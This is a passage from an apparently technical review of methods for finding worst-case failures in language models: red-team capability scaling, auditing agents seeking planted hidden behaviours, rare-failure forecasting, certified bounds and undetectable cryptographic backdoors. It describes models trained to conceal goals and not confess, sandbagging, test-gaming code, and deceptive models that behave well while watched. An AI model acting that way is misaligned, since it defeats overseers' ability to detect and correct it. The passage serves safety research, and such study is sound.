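Panfilov and colleagues used their curve to predict how often human testers will succeed, assuming that a human scores 89.8%. The predicted success rate is 31% against an equally capable target, 11% against one that scores 95% and 0.7% against one that scores 99%. These figures are rough, because the strongest attacker in the study scored only about 62%. They are also sensitive to small differences near the top of the scale. Lowering the target's score from 99% to 98% raises the predicted success rate from 0.7% to 2.3%.

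The success rates may also be too high. The study counted an attack as successful if the HarmBench judge flagged any of up to 25 attempts, and that judge was one of the four that did little better than chance in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The general trend could still hold, but false alarms may explain part of it if they are more common for weaker targets. Replies from smaller models were in fact slightly harder to judge.

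General capability is also an imperfect measure of how well a model defends or attacks. Four early Llama models were much more robust than their capability scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. GPT-Red did about as well as GPT-5.5, the model it started from, on the easier of ten data-theft exercises, but kept making progress on the harder ones after GPT-5.5 had stalled. Training a model to attack can therefore partly make up for a gap in general capability, although Panfilov and colleagues noted that earlier trained attackers often worked poorly on newer targets.

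A capable target could resist an attack because it is safe, or because it recognises the attack and behaves well until a better opportunity comes. A less capable adversary would have difficulty telling these cases apart. This is why the difference in capability matters for Christiano's purposes, and it is the main argument for amplifying the adversary.

### Agents that investigate hidden behaviour

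An auditing agent investigates a model over many steps and reports what seems wrong, without being given a particular failure to produce. This works better for finding hidden goals than a search for jailbreaks does, but it is hard to evaluate because nobody knows all the problems in an ordinary model. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and check whether the agent finds it.

Anthropic first had four teams of people search a model for a hidden objective. Three found it, but a team that knows the answer can't repeat the exercise. The company then built AI agents to do the investigation, and later released Petri, a tool that expands short scenario descriptions into long conversations with a target model.

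*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test with 56 models based on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inserting security flaws into certain code or favouring one country's interests. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all of them not to confess, using two methods of different strength.

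The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while investigating a model, and then made 10 guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers repeated the investigation 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

| Help given to the auditor | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Second model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
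| Second model writes varied conversations, and the target continues as the user | 53.2% |
| Second model writes varied openings for the target's replies | 51.6% |
| Summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second model to produce many different inputs at once. When the auditor wrote these inputs itself, the same techniques did no better than conversation. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text continuation without a second model, the auditor never used text continuation. So the gain came mostly from a wider search, which is a modest form of amplification.

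Petri's results show how a tool can also narrow the search. In 41 of 64 runs with Petri's summaries, the auditor identified models that agree with users even when the users are wrong, up from 17 without them. But it identified models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. Auditors with the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those without, and in half of the runs with summaries they used the questions to test ideas from them. Petri's default scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so they were a poor match for many of the planted behaviours.

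Success rates also varied widely between models. The average across all tools was 51.3% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on those that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. In this harder group, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Text continuation worked in more than 80% of runs with document-trained models, probably because it prompts the target to reproduce the kind of document it was trained on. A model that developed a hidden goal by accident would have no such documents to reproduce. The harder group is therefore probably a better guide to real cases, though it is still artificial.

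Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because developers who received ten suspicions about a new model would have to investigate each one without knowing whether any was right. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often the auditor would accuse a normal model. False accusations are a concern because the human auditors in Taylor and colleagues' exercise confidently suspected innocent models.

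### Does access to internals help?

*AuditBench* also includes five tools that read or change the target's activations. On the easiest group of models, they raised the auditor's average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two groups with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 and 3.8 points. None of them did as well overall as the best conversational tools.

Internals did help in individual cases. In one of the models hostile to AI regulation, the auditor found this hostility by conversation in only 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and with this hint the auditor succeeded in 8 runs. But two of the tools that varied the inputs raised the number to 15 without access to internals.

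Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors often failed to use good evidence. One planted behaviour was cheating on programming tasks by writing code that only returns the answers expected by the tests. The autoencoder revealed features about competitive programming, but the auditors continued to ask general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditors wasted time on them.

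A stronger auditor might make better use of the same evidence, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. But more recent results are not encouraging. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied unexpected behaviours that nobody had planted. They asked agents to predict how changes to a prompt would alter the target's behaviour, then ran the changed prompts to check. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that read only the transcript.

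That is a fairer test than planted behaviour in one respect. The full paper, *Would this change your answer?* (2026), points out that results on planted behaviours vary with the training method and may not carry over to natural ones. Szablewski and colleagues found that no single ranking of training methods held across tools and models, although one method often produced behaviours that were harder to detect from the model's internals. But predicting the effect of a changed prompt is a different task from finding deception, so internals might still help when a model hides something that leaves no trace in the transcript.

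The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) also concludes that current tools don't clearly help such agents, citing work by Karvonen and colleagues. It still considers the approach promising in principle, because hiding deception from a capable agent with many different tools should be difficult for a model.

Some of the difficulty comes from tools such as activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the answers are often too vague to check, and that the oracles make up details when pressed for specifics. Many of their apparent successes may come from reconstructing text near the activation, which an auditor could read directly.

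Oracles can also become bad at reporting a particular concept when they are trained on activations from models that are hiding it, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found. The information could still be present in the activations, so an oracle's failure to report a concept is weak evidence that the model isn't hiding it. Hubinger's amplified overseer would face the same risk if it relied on a tool trained on M's activations.

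These results concern only agents that read a model's internals and reason about them. BEEAR's gradient search and the fine-tuning that exposed sandbagging in Taylor and colleagues' exercise used access to the model's internals without having to interpret them. *AuditBench* gave its auditor neither method, so it doesn't test whether an agent would do better with them.

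## What can be concluded when no failure is found

Suppose an adversary attacks a model for a month and finds no catastrophic failure. Developers might want to draw any of four conclusions:

- The adversary found no failure.
- No failure exists within the set of inputs or perturbations that the adversary searched.
- Failures are so rare in deployment that developers can expect none.
- The model has no catastrophic failures at all.

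If an adversary attacks a model for a month and finds no failure, we learn only that this adversary found none. We need further evidence to conclude that the set it searched contains no failures, or that the model will rarely fail in deployment, and neither conclusion implies the other. If the search covered only chemistry questions, the model might have no failures there but fail every day on programming questions. It might also have a known failure in the searched set that almost nobody will ever trigger.

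| Method | What a clean result supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random tests on realistic inputs | Failures are uncommon in use that resembles the tests | Real use may differ from the tests or be far larger |
| Search for inputs with an adversary | This adversary found no failure with this much effort | A better adversary might find one |
| Gradient search over activations | The search found no damaging perturbation within the bound | The search may have missed one, or a real trigger may fall outside the bound |
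| Forecasts and probability estimates | Failures have a low estimated probability for a chosen range of inputs | The assumptions about rare cases may be false |
| Certified bounds | No failure exists in the set that the proof covers | The set or the definition of failure may leave out what matters |

None of these methods currently shows that a language model has no catastrophic failures. A proof could do so in principle, but it would have to cover every possible input and define catastrophe correctly.

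### Recognising a good enough adversary

Rohin Shah raised a problem in the comments on Christiano's 2018 suggestion that developers could make the adversary's task easier. With enough extra information, an adversary might plausibly find every way a model can fail, but it would be very hard to know that it had, and a single missed failure could cause a catastrophe. Developers would need a strong argument that the adversary finds every failure. They can't infer this from the adversary no longer finding any, because Christiano's training loop ends after N games without a win, which happens whether the model is safe or the adversary has reached the limit of its ability.

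Developers can test how reliably an adversary finds failures by planting some for it to find, but this gives limited assurance. If the adversary finds all 30 of 30 planted failures, developers can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about one in ten failures of that kind. Failures that nobody planted may also be harder to find.

Shah also expected worst-case guarantees to require too much computation. Shah's intuition was that they would take orders of magnitude more queries to the model and the checker than training does, and that the ratio would grow as the environment became more complex. This intuition is weaker if the training data already cover everything the environment can do, but training then requires much more computation.

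Christiano replied that this may not be true in general, because the property developers want to guarantee may be easy even when the training task is hard. By an easy property he meant, for example, one that a model with random weights already has, or one that some model close to any given model has. A random network won't design a weapon, for instance, because that takes skill. If learning a useful task takes almost all of a model's capacity and avoiding catastrophe takes little, checking for catastrophe might not add much work. It also helps if the model satisfies the property by a comfortable margin, because a crude proof may then be enough.

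This is a reasonable answer about the resources required, but it doesn't explain how to recognise a sufficient adversary. It also works better for some catastrophes than others. An agent that manages a company's database has to be able to delete records, so developers can't make it safe just by leaving out that ability. It has to learn when to delete them, which may be as hard as learning the rest of its job.

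### Forecasting from the worst cases in a sample

An ordinary test records whether one reply was harmful. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe reply once might get a harmful reply if it is sent 10,000 times. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful reply the query's elicitation probability, p. They used the highest values of p in a small sample of queries to forecast what would happen in a much larger one.

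They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. The forecast assumes that, for large n,

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = a\,Q(n) + b, \quad\text{so}\quad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The constants a and b come from fitting a straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample. The formula p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))) then converts Q(n) back to a probability.

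The straight line depends on an assumption about the tail, the small share of queries with the highest scores. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, which makes the line approximately straight far enough into the tail.

For example, suppose developers test 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. A line through these two points has a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.5, and gives these forecasts:

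| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

If the developers had sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful. But according to the forecast, a deployment 100 times larger will probably include a query that produces a harmful reply about once in 60 attempts.

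Many small risks can also add up. If 500,000 queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 39%. Jones and colleagues found that this combined risk could be high even when no single query was likely to cause a failure.

The main tests used requests for instructions on making dangerous chemicals and biological substances, and mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% figure cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the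 time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

The largest deployments in these tests were about a thousand times the size of the sample, and the sample and deployment queries came from the same source. The tests didn't cover users changing their behaviour or attackers adapting. The forecast would also fail for a sharp trigger such as the factors of RSA-2048, because the highest scores among ordinary queries don't show that the score will jump from near 0 to near 1 on the trigger.

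### Estimating a probability without an example

Researchers could try to calculate the probability of a failure from the model's weights, even when no sample contains that failure. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes treating the model and the catastrophe checker as one large network that outputs 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The adversary then only has to supply a process for generating inputs, rather than a catastrophic input, and researchers estimate how often that process would produce a catastrophe.

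One method follows the distribution of activations through the network:

1. Describe the distribution of inputs, for example by the average of each number and how the numbers vary together.
2. Calculate an approximate description of the activations after the first layer.
3. Repeat this for each layer.
4. At the end, calculate how much of the distribution leads to an output of 1.

Suppose the network fails when a final score is above 0, and the calculation gives the score an average of −5 and a standard deviation of 1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the chance of failure is about 3 in 10 million. If they follow a distribution with heavier tails (a Student's t with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), the chance is about 7 in 10,000, more than 2,000 times higher. A sample of 200 inputs would probably contain no failures in either case, so developers couldn't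 use such a sample to choose between the two estimates.

Assumptions about independence matter even more. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. The probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but 1 in 100 if a single cause activates all of them.

The Alignment Research Center considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how the network computed its values. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks whether the answers match. They always match, but a method that can't model the function treats the answers as two independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

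Another flaw is that the modelled distribution may include activations that no input could produce. A network that checks its own consistency will then appear to fail checks that it always passes in reality. If the distribution includes only activations that inputs can produce, it corresponds to some distribution of real inputs, and the estimate can be above zero only if those include a catastrophic input. Finding such an input is the search that the method was supposed to avoid. The Alignment Research Center therefore suggests using summary quantities, such as averages and correlations, that don't have to come from any complete distribution.

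Even rough estimates might distinguish a deceptive model from a benign one. A deceptive model has to detect whether it is being tested, and it will probably make an occasional mistake, whereas a benign model is very unlikely to carry out a complicated catastrophic action by accident. But the estimates fail if the deceptive model can identify catastrophic actions that the checker can never recognise, because it can limit itself to those. They also fail if the model would act catastrophically only on a particular future input that the developers haven't included in their distribution.

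### Tests on small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimates of this kind on transformers with one, two and four layers. They generated random inputs of eight types, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They used about 4.3 billion samples to measure the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model, so random sampling would almost always have found nothing.

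Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for the change. Each input x that produces the output counts as p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. For example, if one such input has a probability of 1 in a million under p and 1 in 10 under q, it should appear about 100 times in 1,000 samples. Each appearance counts as 1/100,000, so the input adds (100 × 1/100,000)/1,000, or 1 in a million, to the estimate. Importance sampling still has to find inputs that produce the output, as an adversary does.

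The other two methods used activation extrapolation, which can estimate the probability of an output without finding an input that produces it. The better one, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits the final activations into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose an output needs an unusual value in both parts, and each value occurs once in 1,000 inputs. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about 10 of each but probably none with both. Combining every first part with every second part gives 100 million pairs, of which about 100 have both values, so the estimate is 1 in a million. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent.

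Wu and Hilton scored each estimate q of a true probability p with the loss p/q − log(p/q) − 1. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The table gives the average losses, where lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Extrapolation with a normal curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
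| Extrapolation with QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, each token separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, tokens together | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did better than QLD on average at every model size. QLD beat both versions of importance sampling in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input type, Spanish words on the one-layer model. The version that changes tokens separately worked best on the smallest model, and the version that changes them together worked best on the largest, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. QLD got worse as the models grew. Giving it many more samples didn't close the gap, which suggests that its independence assumption was the problem.

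Importance sampling can fail where extrapolation succeeds. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 1 in 2²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output.

The published comparison also favours methods that often return zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because their loss isn't defined for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that developers wouldn't know the true probabilities. They introduced a loss that handles zeros and a new estimation method. The method moves in steps towards activations that produce the rare output and multiplies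 the probabilities of the steps to estimate how likely that output is.

When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the older ones on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. QLD tends to overestimate, so it beat the new method when underestimates counted much more. For catastrophic failures, a method that overestimates may well be preferable, although developers who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence rather than certified limits, partly because the activations they find may not correspond to any real text.

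Methods that estimate probabilities without sampling have worked best on untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied simple networks with random weights. They tracked averages, correlations and more complicated relationships between activations through the layers. On a network with four hidden layers, their method used about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. It estimated the probability of events that occur about 2 times in a million with an error under 30%. Such events are 100 times too rare for that many samples to detect.

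Training gives weights a structure that this method doesn't account for, so the result doesn't yet carry over to trained models. Depth is also a problem, because with eight hidden layers the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling at the width tested. The theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again on a wider network.

### Estimates for larger models

Stepwise methods can also work on a large model's replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, write extremely long replies. Its method starts with random prompts, keeps those that get the longest replies, generates similar prompts and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the top 10%, and 30% of the last group reaches the target length, the estimated probability of a reply that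 long is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. The method needed as few as 200 replies.

These probabilities apply to prompts that a program generated from another model's token embeddings, and they changed when Eshra and colleagues used a different model's embeddings. They therefore advise against treating the probabilities as failure rates in deployment. The method also needs partial failures to guide it, such as replies that are somewhat too long, and a trigger that causes either complete failure or none doesn't produce them.

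In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use altered activations to estimate how often the original model would give a harmful reply to a fixed query. They steer a copy of the model towards harmful replies, collect what it writes and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the steered copy. If the steered copy writes a harmful reply with probability 0.2 and the original with probability 2 in 10 million, the reply counts as one millionth of a failure. This avoids part of the problem with unreachable states, because the estimate is about ordinary text from the unaltered model. But it covers only the queries in the dataset, so it would not detect a trigger that is missing from them.

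### What a certified bound proves

A certified bound is a proof that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a set. Interval bound propagation, one of the simplest ways to get such a proof, tracks the range of each unit layer by layer, as in the earlier a − b example.

Suppose x₁ is between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3. A small network computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 0.5), \quad z = h_1 + h_2,$$

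and fails if z is above 1. The possible range is 0.1 to 0.5 for h₁ and 0 to 0.4 for h₂, so z must be between 0.1 and 0.9. This proves that the network can't fail on any of the infinitely many inputs in the set.

The true range of z is only 0.3 to 0.7, because a change in x₂ that raises h₁ lowers h₂ by the same amount. If failure began at 0.8 instead of 1, the network would still be safe, but the calculation couldn't prove it. In *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues (2019) use the term "sound but incomplete" for a related method with the same limitation, meaning that its proofs are correct but it can't prove every true claim. Christiano's slack helps here because a network with a comfortable margin can pass even when the bound is loose.

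An adversary's result gives a lower limit on the worst case. If a gradient search finds an input with z = 0.65 and the upper limit is 0.9, the worst case is somewhere between the two. A search alone can't supply the upper limit, however long it runs.

The bounds tend to loosen with depth because each layer adds to the error from treating related numbers as unrelated. Suppose every layer takes two numbers and passes on their sum and their difference. If both inputs are between −1 and 1, two layers turn (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁, 2x₂), so the true range is −2 to 2. Interval propagation gives −4 to 4, which is twice as wide. This ratio doubles with every two layers, so after 20 layers the calculated range is 1,024 times as wide as the true range.

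More precise methods track some relationships between units but require more computation. Developers can also train a network to have tight bounds. Kohli and colleagues report that this reduced the provable error rate on two standard collections of small images. In principle, developers could use the same approach with LAT by starting from a range for each perturbed activation. A successful proof would cover every perturbation within those ranges, including ones that gradient search misses. But a simple interval bound would probably be useless after dozens of transformer layers.

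A proof also needs an exact definition of failure. For an image classifier, failure can be defined as the label changing when each pixel changes by less than a set amount. "Catastrophe" has no comparable formula. Whether a command to delete a database is catastrophic depends on whether a backup exists and what the owner wanted, and the model's input might not contain either fact.

Developers could use a trained checker as the definition, but the proof would then cover only the checker's verdicts. A proof that every output scores below the threshold of Redwood's injury classifier would still allow the sentence about the exploding eyes. Christiano suggested using a slow, accurate model of a human overseer instead, since nobody would need to run it after deployment. This would be a better definition, but developers would still have to trust the model of the overseer.

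### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

There may be some failures that no practical inspection can find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can hide a backdoor so that finding it would require breaking a cryptographic system.

A trainer can plant a backdoor in any model using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature check to the model and makes it misbehave when the input contains a valid signature. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the original model. Someone who could read the weights might notice the check.

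Another construction is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to specific algorithms that build a model on randomly generated features. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers. Both constructions depend on standard cryptographic assumptions, roughly that no efficient program can solve certain problems. Researchers widely believe these assumptions but haven't proved them.

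The results rule out a general test that can efficiently show that any given model from an untrusted supplier is free of backdoors. They don't show that such backdoors arise by accident, or that developers who control their own training can't prevent them. An honest developer can choose the random numbers in a way others can check. The construction for random features also doesn't directly apply to an ordinary transformer.

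*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can only influence the labels on training examples has less power. If training on labelled examples installs a working backdoor, it has taught the model to recognise the trigger, so a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and use the resulting model as a detector. A trigger that is too hard to learn can't be installed this way. In experiments on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers and defenders both succeeded when the secret key was easy and did no better than chance when it was hard.

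The defender in this proof already has examples of the trigger, which developers lack when their search has found nothing. The theorem also covers only triggers introduced through labels, so it does not apply to a capable model that acquires a hidden goal in training and chooses its own trigger, such as the solution to a puzzle that it predicts somebody will solve.

Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble any program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs. ARC considers the possibility that a model's weights could be scrambled like this, which would make analysing the finished model hopeless in the worst case. It proposes watching the training process instead and recording each new structure as it forms, before anything can hide it. ARC doesn't yet fully understand how to do this even for a simple but non-trivial example. It would also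 require access to the whole training run, so a company that downloads somebody else's model couldn't do it.
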